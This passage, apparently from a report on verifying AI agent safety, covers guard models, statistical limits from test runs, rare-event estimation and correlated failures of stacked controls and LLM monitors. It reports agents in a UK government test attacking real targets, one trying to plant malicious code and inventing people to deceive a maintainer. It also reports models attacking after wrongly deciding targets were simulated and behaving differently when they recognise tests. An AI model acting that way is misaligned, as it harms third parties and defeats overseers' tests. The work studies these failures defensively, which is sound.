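The original study's results poorly fit Dantas and colleagues' explanation for the gap, which is that agents blocked from one unsafe route substituted others. Without any checker, the share of safe and correct completions was already between 0% and 2.6%, so blocking cannot have caused the low figures. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, this share rose from 0.7% to 4.7% when a checker with the written rules was added. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right result by breaking a rule in 21.2% of retail runs without a checker and in 20.9% with one.

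The most common violation was using identifying details that came from neither the customer nor the company's records. Sah and colleagues' main example comes from the design without a checker, so no refusal had prompted it. Their audit found such details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, which suggests that the audit and the checker did not count the same violations. Only 28 runs contained three rejections in a row, and the checker gave the same reason each time, so those agents were repeating themselves rather than looking for another route. The OpenAI case is better evidence for substitution, although it is a single company's account of a few incidents.

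The τ-bench study does show that a high interception rate can coexist with almost no safe completions. Its agents were weak and mostly failed whether or not the checker intervened. Runs in which the checker rejected something, and nothing else went wrong, reached the correct result 18.7% of the time, against 21.3% for runs with no rejection or error. Designs with a checker also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Sah and colleagues call this extra processing the "verifier tax", while Dantas and colleagues use the phrase for the gap between safe actions and safe tasks.

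The review rates the certainty of the finding as "Very Low", the bottom level of GRADE, a scale that medical researchers developed for grading evidence. The rating means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. Dantas and colleagues chose it because the finding comes from one unreplicated study in one narrow domain, with no confidence intervals for the main figures. Seven of the review's nine principal claims have the same rating. The claim they grade, that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely, also goes further than the original study's results.

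A more capable agent with a different kind of control did much better. Agent-C, a system described by Dantas and colleagues, generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one instead of just refusing. In a test on retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance with the stated rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. A control can therefore make an agent safer without making it less useful, at least where the rules are explicit and the range of actions is limited.

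### Predicting risk as it accumulates

Some newer controls estimate where a run is heading before each action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) builds this into the agent, using a compressed summary of the run to steer the model's choice of action. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes the more common arrangement, in which a separate guard model assesses the agent's work without altering the agent.

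Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, present a guard of the separate kind. Their motivating example is close to the office agent: an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Before each action, DreamGuard does the following:

1. A language model with fixed weights converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
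2. A small neural network combines these with its summary of the run so far. The summary has a fixed size, so a check late in a long run takes no longer than an early one.
3. The network predicts what state the run would be in after the action.
4. From that prediction it computes two scores between 0 and 1. The hazard score $p_t$ estimates whether this action would cause harm directly, and the drift score $q_t$ estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.
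5. It keeps two averages of the drift score. One covers the last few steps. The other fades gradually, with $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,q_t$, so that weak signs of trouble count for more if they persist.
6. It combines the hazard score and the two averages into one risk score. If $r_t$ is the recent average and the $w$'s are weights, the combination has the form $S_t = 1 - (1 - w_1 p_t)(1 - w_2 m_t)(1 - w_3 r_t)$.
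7. It blocks the action if the hazard score is above one threshold, and holds it if the combined score is above another. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The combined score can be high even when no single part is high. With weights of 1 and values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.75.

During training, the network first learns to predict what the agent will observe next, then learns from runs in which the first hazardous action is labeled. The target drift score is 1 at that action and one step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, about 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

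Lin and colleagues use only safe runs to set the threshold for holding an action. They take the highest combined score in each of $n$ safe runs, sort these scores from low to high and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of safe runs that set off an alarm. With 99 safe runs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If later safe runs come from the same source, at most about 5% of them should set off an alarm. The procedure sets no such limit on missed harms, which a bound on residual risk has to cover.

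Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift runs and tested it on other runs from the same collection. It caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. The percentages for every system in this test are consistent with 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which case DreamGuard missed one unsafe run and raised one false alarm. DreamGuard also receives the task instructions, and in SafetyDrift the type of task predicts most violations. Its warnings came 3.63 steps before the hazard on average, earlier than any step the training targets marked as risky. Recognising the type of task could partly explain how early the warnings came.

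DreamGuard performed worse on three other benchmarks, where Lin and colleagues kept the same thresholds. It caught between 74.2% and 77.2% of unsafe runs and flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe ones. These benchmarks mostly contain actions that cause immediate harm, so they do not test whether DreamGuard can predict risk that builds up slowly outside the collection it trained on.

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on a working agent, GPT-5.1 with simulated tools, in 100 cases of at most six steps each. Of the 48 unsafe cases, the agent handled 9 safely without a guard, 35 with DreamGuard and 32 with TS-Guard, the next-best guard. Of the 52 harmless cases, it completed 49 without a guard and 47 with DreamGuard.

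### From a test result to a claim

In the live test's 100 short cases, an agent with DreamGuard behaved safely much more often than the same agent without it. This result is useful to a developer choosing between guards, but it does not measure how often the office agent would behave safely, because that agent takes 200 steps a run and receives different mail.

The office agent's developer could run the same kind of test on full-length tasks. If 50 of 1,000 runs leaked a file without the guard and 10 of 1,000 did with it, the developer could report that the guard cut leaks by 80% on those tasks. To use the result to set an upper bound on next month's leaks, the developer would need a confidence limit on the measured rate and a reason to expect next month's tasks, attacks and model to match the test. Including the approval prompt's 90% cut would also require evidence that the prompt and the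 guard do not fail on the same runs. Ruling out a certain kind of leak altogether would require a control whose behaviour can be proved, and DreamGuard's learned scores come with no such proof.

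## What testing can show about rare harmful runs

Suppose that the office agent completes 3,000 test runs without leaking a file. An agent that leaks in 1 run in 10,000 would pass the same test 74% of the time, so the result does not show that the leak rate is zero. The developer can still use it to put an upper limit on the rate, because an agent with a high leak rate would probably have failed.

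### From clean runs to an upper limit

If each run leaks with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ runs are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$. This limit of about $3/n$ is called the *zero-failure rule*. An agent whose leak rate is above $p_U$ has less than a 5% chance of a clean test.

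The 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of a leak in each run. At 10,000 runs a month, that still allows for ten leaks a month. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Supporting the limit of 1 in a million in the developer's written claim takes about 3 million, or 25 years of the organisation's normal use.

A requirement for a whole year is stricter still. For a 95% chance that a year's 120,000 runs contain no leak, $(1-p)^{120{,}000}$ must be at least 0.95, so $p$ can be at most about 4.3 in 10 million. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence takes about 7 million clean runs. The 95% appears twice because the organisation wants both a high chance of a clean year and high confidence in the rate used to calculate that chance.

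If the test does produce leaks, the developer can use the *Clopper-Pearson limit*. For $k$ leaks in $n$ runs, it is the rate at which $k$ or fewer leaks would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

When $k = 0$, this reduces to the zero-failure rule. For two leaks in 1,000 runs, it gives 0.63%, slightly above the rounded 0.6% in the earlier safety-report example.

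| Leaks found | Limit from 3,000 runs | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance and report every test. An agent with a leak rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-run test without a leak. If the developer repeats the test 14 times, each time after a prompt change that makes no difference, the chance of at least one clean result is about even, and reporting only that result would be misleading.

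The runs must also be independent draws from the conditions the claim covers. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent either always leaks on a given task or never does. The test has then sampled only 30 tasks, and the limit on the share of tasks that cause a leak is 9.5%.

### How long the testing takes

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is then about $10^{10}$ hours, and they calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure:

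| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant flight systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

An AI agent is much easier to copy than an aircraft. If a run takes twenty minutes, 7 million runs take about 270 years of agent time, but 10,000 copies working in parallel would finish in about ten days. The computing may be expensive, but the test is feasible, unlike the aircraft test.

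Someone also has to decide whether each run caused harm, a burden that Butler and Finelli mention for ordinary software too. At five minutes a run, checking 7 million runs would take one person about 290 working years. An automatic checker takes less labor but misses some leaks. If it detects a share $s$ of them and finds none in a test of $n$ runs, the limit is about $3/(ns)$. A checker that catches 80% of leaks therefore raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.125%, provided that the developer knows the 80% figure and that it applies to the leaks that matter.

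Long tests are still needed even when developers fix the failures they find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because frequent faults tend to show up early and the remaining faults are rarer. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

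Butler and Finelli extrapolate a similar trend for a program in which each repair made failures less likely. To reach the aircraft requirement, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take an expected 340,000 years. The calculation assumes that each repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time again. For the office agent, a new instruction that stops one leak may cause another, so a cautious developer restarts the count of clean runs after each change.

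### What a clean record predicts

The zero-failure rule limits the leak rate but does not give the probability that next month will be clean. That requires a prior belief about the rate, which the developer then updates on the test. Littlewood and Strigini do this for a program that has worked for a time $t_0$ without failing. If the observer begins with no knowledge of the failure rate, which they represent by a particular prior distribution, the chance of a further time $t$ without failure is

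$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a clean period of any length, the chance that the next period of the same length will also be clean is 50%. If we count runs instead of hours, 3,000 clean runs give the office agent a 23% chance of a clean month and a 2.4% chance of a clean year. To reach a 95% chance of a clean year, the developer needs 19 clean years, or about 2.3 million runs. This is fewer than the 7 million above because the formula averages over possible leak rates, while the 7 million runs are needed to set an upper bound on the rate itself.

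A stronger prior belief in the system's reliability improves the prediction, but nearly all of the confidence may then come from that belief rather than from the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test starts.

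Such a belief could come from the developer's record with earlier products. If each new product has the same unknown chance of meeting its target, and the observer starts out knowing nothing about that chance, then after $n$ successes in a row the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successful agents, this probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh falls short. The formula also assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. They conclude that adding a good record to a clean test raises confidence only moderately.

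### Conservative Bayesian inference

A standard Bayesian update requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible leak rate, and few people could defend that much detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only the part of the belief they can justify, then takes the worst answer among all the distributions consistent with that part.

Suppose a review of the office agent's design justifies 90% confidence that its leak rate is at most 1 in a million. The guaranteed confidence in that limit stays at 90% however many clean runs follow. In the worst case, the 90% probability lies exactly at the limit and the other 10% lies just above it, and a clean test is almost equally likely at both rates.

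Clean runs can support a slightly looser limit. For 2 in a million, the worst case places 90% of the belief at exactly 1 in a million and 10% just above 2 in a million. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-n/10^6}}{0.9\,e^{-n/10^6} + 0.1\,e^{-2n/10^6}}.$$

With 3,000 runs this is 90.03%, so the test has added almost nothing. With 3 million it is about 99.4%.

A belief that leaks are impossible supports a stronger guarantee. The assessor might have a proof that the mail program blocks every labelled file, and be 90% confident that the proof's assumptions hold. In the worst case, the remaining 10% falls on whatever leak rate makes future clean runs least likely. Even then, after any number of clean runs, there is at least a 97.4% chance that the same number again will be clean, compared with 50% when the assessor starts from ignorance. After a test of only 3,000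 clean runs, the guaranteed chance of a year without leaks is 91%, barely more than the assessor's original 90% confidence.

Prior evidence can therefore support conclusions that testing alone cannot, but only if it would justify high confidence before the test. A developer's general optimism about a new model would not be enough. The calculation also assumes the 90% is right and provides no way to verify it.

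### Forecasting from more common failures

Another approach is to measure moderately rare failures and extrapolate to rarer ones. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that an answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Even when a developer sees no bad answers in testing, some requests have a higher elicitation probability than others, and a larger deployment will probably include requests with higher probabilities than any in the test.

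The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each request in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in $n$, to forecast the worst of $n$ requests.

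Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, explains the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern for which the line is approximately straight.

Suppose that the worst of 100 office tasks has a leak probability of $10^{-4}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and under this method it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of tasks. The forecast is $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000 tasks, and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

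Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce the unwanted behaviour. In most tests, they defined that behaviour as giving one specific sentence, because they could calculate its probability without sampling thousands of answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

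In a smaller experiment with full answers, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast when the worst request would have a more than 50% chance of producing that keyword.

A forecast that is too low a third of the time can warn a developer about a risk, but it is not an upper bound. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They also assume that requests after deployment come from the same source as the test requests, and they extrapolate by at most a factor of a thousand.

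With this method, a developer would need tens of thousands of agent runs to measure a leak probability of 1 in 10,000 on a single task, so measuring 1,000 tasks could take tens of millions. Calculating the probability of one sentence can't replace these runs, because the agent can leak the same file through a huge number of different sequences of actions.

### Making rare failures more common

A researcher can make the failure more frequent and then correct for the increase, rather than extrapolate. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an early study of this idea for language models, compared two approaches. *Importance sampling* searched for inputs that produced the rare output. The other approach fitted a distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculated how often that distribution would produce the output, so it did not need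 to find an example.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same problem using small models and single-word outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For the rarest outputs, the search often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. The fitted distribution tended to overestimate, because it treated parts of the model's internal state as independent when they were not. Their own method was often more accurate when they penalised errors in both directions equally, but the fitted distribution could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An overestimate is the safer error for a bound, but the fitted distribution is not guaranteed to always overestimate.

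Other researchers keep the request fixed and study the model's random choice of answer. They draw answers from an altered model $q$ that misbehaves more often than the original model $p$, and give each bad answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. The estimate from $N$ answers is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_j)}{q(y_j)}\,\Phi(y_j),$$

where $\Phi(y_j)$ is 1 if answer $y_j$ is bad and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives ten bad answers in 1,000, and each was 10,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 1% divided by 10,000, or 1 in a million.

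In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted models' internal state away from refusing harmful requests, which let them estimate harm probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. They also showed that testing each request once is inadequate. When they took the single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Harmless rewording of a request could change its harm probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in actual use.

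Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model. The training rewards it for moving towards the rare event and penalises it for departing too far from the original. In most of their tests, the event was a particular word or word fragment appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens, the units of text that a model generates. They chose such events because they could check the true probabilities independently. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates using 128 samples were within about a factor of 15 of the true value.

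This accuracy depends on the altered model covering every important way the event can happen. Suppose the original agent leaks by e-mail in 1 run in a million and through a shared folder in 9 runs in a million. An altered agent that leaks more by e-mail, but no more through folders, will almost certainly show no folder leak in 1,000 runs. The estimate will be 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate, yet the samples may look consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues warn that their check on the weights does not guarantee that every route is covered.

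The weights become harder to control over a long run, because each is a product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is 1.6 after 50 tokens and about $10^{43}$ after 10,000. Yang and colleagues motivate their method with autonomous agents, but their 50-token tests do not show that it works for whole agent runs.

A more natural method for long runs is to copy those that are partway to a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does this for text by generating more continuations of unfinished answers that seem likely to reach the rare event. The office agent's developer could start 10,000 runs and save the complete state of the files and mailboxes whenever the agent opened a confidential file unnecessarily. If this happened in 100 runs, the developer could continue each one 100 times from its saved state. Fifty leaks in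 those 10,000 continuations would give an estimated leak rate of 1/100 × 50/10,000, or 5 in 100,000 runs.

Each continuation starts from a state the agent really reached, so a planted e-mail that caused the agent to open the file is still there when the agent decides whether to send the file. This avoids the mistake of testing each stage from a fresh start and multiplying the rates. But continuations from the same saved state are not independent, so they cannot be counted as 10,000 separate runs when calculating the Clopper-Pearson limit. The method also depends on recognising which states are dangerous.

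### When use differs from the test

If a supplier replaces the underlying model, the old runs are evidence about a different agent. The developer would need 25 years of normal use to collect the 3 million clean runs its claim requires, and it is unlikely to keep the same model that long.

Attacks cause a different problem, because attackers can make hostile runs more common than they were in testing. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 office runs involves a hostile e-mail, and the 3,000 test runs reflect this. They contain about three hostile runs, and three clean runs support a limit of only 63% on the leak rate under attack. If attackers send a hostile e-mail into every run next month, the test supports only that 63% limit, rather than its overall limit of 0.1%. Testing hostile runs separately helps, but only against the attacks that the testers tried. *SCARCE* (2026) concerns the chance of a violation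 per turn when a given fraction of users are hostile. That chance depends on the fraction and on what those users do, and real attackers can change both.

Long runs are also harder to test. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability of failure changes over time, a tester has to estimate it at each point of interest, which takes even more tests. Each run also takes longer to sample. The most serious incident in a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. At that length, 3,000 runs would take almost twelve years of agent time.

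### What 10 runs in 122 can show

AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test under "deliberately permissive conditions", in which agents had access to the open internet and AISI had disabled some safety filters. AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets outside the test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

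Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) had an incident, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 13.5%. The runs were not independent and did not all have the same chance of an incident. If they had met both requirements, AISI could have said with 95% confidence that this chance was at most 13.5% under the same conditions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. If the runs were divided equally, at about 17 per model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in at least eight of its runs, or nearly half, while the five models with no incidents had about 87 clean runs in total. A single limit of 13.5% would be far too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for most of the others.

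The runs also influenced one another. One agent left account credentials and public offers of collaboration on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and reused the credentials. An incident in one run could therefore make incidents in others more likely, so the 122 runs may provide much less information than 122 independent runs would.

Even a perfect interval would describe only those permissive conditions. A review by Anthropic shows how much conditions can matter. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about 1 in 47,000 runs, with an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 if the runs were independent and the review missed no incidents.

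AISI's observed rate is almost 4,000 times higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies tested different models and tasks and counted different events. AISI also gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's test environments were meant to be sealed and the models reached the internet only because of a misconfiguration. Neither rate would apply to an office agent with ordinary tasks and working safety filters.

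### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test runs and never causes harm in those, only the remaining $1-r$ are informative, and the zero-failure limit becomes about

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

With 3,000 clean runs and $r$ = 90%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs support no limit. The developer usually doesn't know $r$, and asking the model or reading its reasoning may not reveal it.

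The opposite error can also occur, when a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, it had told the model in the prompt that the model had no internet access. Mythos 5 at one point concluded that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to thinking it was in a simulation and continued. Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised that it had reached real systems and attacked anyway. A newer research prototype worked out that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic wanted.

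After their own incident, AISI researchers recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

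A developer therefore cannot discard a harmful test run just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such runs as important evidence of a failure. The model might give the same invalid reason in real use. If the developer removes those runs from the count, the calculated limit will be too low.

Runs from real use avoid the mismatch between test conditions and real use, at least for the period they cover. A month of 10,000 runs without a leak supports an upper limit of 0.03% on the leak rate for that month's mix of work, if the organisation would have noticed every leak. To learn about rarer leaks this way, the organisation has to keep using the agent without yet knowing how rare they are.

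## Combining the failure rates of several controls

Suppose that the office agent passes each file through a redaction tool before e-mailing it, and that the tool fails on 10% of the files that need redacting. Running the tool twice would cut the failure rate to 1% (10% of 10%) only if the second pass failed independently of the first. If the tool fails because it does not recognise a certain format of account number, it will miss the number both times, and the failure rate will stay at 10%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show why a safety calculation should not assume independence.

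Developers often combine different controls so that one can stop what another misses. This is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates its appeal with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but they could all fail together 10% of the time if they share a blind spot.

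### What two failure rates imply

Let two controls fail with probabilities $p$ and $q$. However their failures are related,

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1) \le P(\text{both fail}) \le \min(p,\,q),$$

$$\max(p,\,q) \le P(\text{at least one fails}) \le \min(1,\,p+q).$$

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. The two controls can fail together at most as often as the better one fails, and the upper limit on the probability that at least one fails is again the union bound. Knowing only $p$ and $q$, we cannot narrow these bounds, because for each limit there is a pattern of failures that reaches it exactly.

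The bounds for "both fail" apply when either control would be enough to stop the harm, for instance when a person checks a file after the tool has redacted it. The bounds for "at least one fails" apply when a single failure is enough to cause harm, for instance when an e-mail has two attachments that both need redacting. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, the possible results are:

| | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
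|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| At least one fails | 10% | 14.5% | 15% |

Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous for backup controls. For the chance that at least one control fails, the assumption gives a figure close to the maximum, which is too high if the failures tend to coincide. For the chance that a control and its backup both fail, the assumption can give a figure that is far too low. If one control fails 5% of the time and its backup fails 10% of the time, independence implies that both fail 0.5% of the time. A developer who knows nothing about how the failures coincide can guarantee only that the rate is at most 5%, which is ten times higher and no better than the first control alone.

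### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, the versions run side by side and a voter accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tests this idea. Twenty-seven students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

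Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results because of rounding. More than one program overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Around half of the faults involved two or more programs.

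The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding.

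Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Using the original specification, they accepted 48 programs in three programming languages, written by agents running on a range of models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The agents often went wrong where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

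Majority voting among three programs still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The cut would have been far larger if the programs had failed independently. The 115 coincidences expected in that case are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs, so it would have failed about 0.3 times on average, a cut of more than 99.9%.

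### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli show how much a combined failure rate can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose three versions of a control program each fail once in a million executions, and the system fails when at least two are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in a trillion executions, or about 1 in 100 million per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, by their calculation, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

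An experiment could reveal strong dependence but could not confirm independence at such low rates. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and calculate a system failure rate about 300 times too low.

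The same problem arises with an agent's controls. The exact rate at which two controls both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}).$$

The last term is the second control's failure rate on whatever got past the first, which may be much higher than its overall failure rate. Suppose the office agent's approval prompt misses 1% of attempted leaks, or about 300 in 30,000 attempts. If a monitor then catches all 300, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on its miss rate for those cases. Multiplying this by the prompt's 1% gives a limit of about 1 in 10,000 for the two controls together. The developer could get the same limit by treating the two controls as one and counting 30,000 attempts without a leak. Splitting the system into layers therefore saves no testing unless the developer has some other reason to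 believe that the failures are independent.

### Language models as monitors

A developer might hope that one company's language model will catch what another company's model misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often controls on agents' actions fail together, using 560 actions that a control should have blocked. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

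| Pair of controls | Missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second model caught only about half of what the first missed. The rate at which the rules and the model both missed an action was close to what independence would predict, but Yang did not establish that they are independent, largely because the sample was too small. The seven actions that both missed give a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% on the joint miss rate for similar actions. This limit does not assume independence because the pair was tested as a whole.

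A control's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack of controls. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the number of harmful actions the rule layer missed on its own, but they caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through. The original rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection from areas they did not cover, so even failures independent of the other controls' failures would have been of limited use there.

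Yang's miss rates also depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch. GPT-5.5, for example, missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted and 9.8% if they did not. In the table, referrals count as catches, which is reasonable only if someone reviews them and makes the right decision.

Studies of language models that judge text, rather than agents' actions, also find shared errors:

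- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from smaller open models carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine mostly older models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that independent judges would have achieved.
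- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and between accurate models. Among the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, the average correlation was about the same for models from different companies (0.42) as for models from one company (0.40). Strong and weak models shared few errors, but a vote among six strong and five weak models was right less often (91.5%) than a vote among the three strong models above (93.3%).

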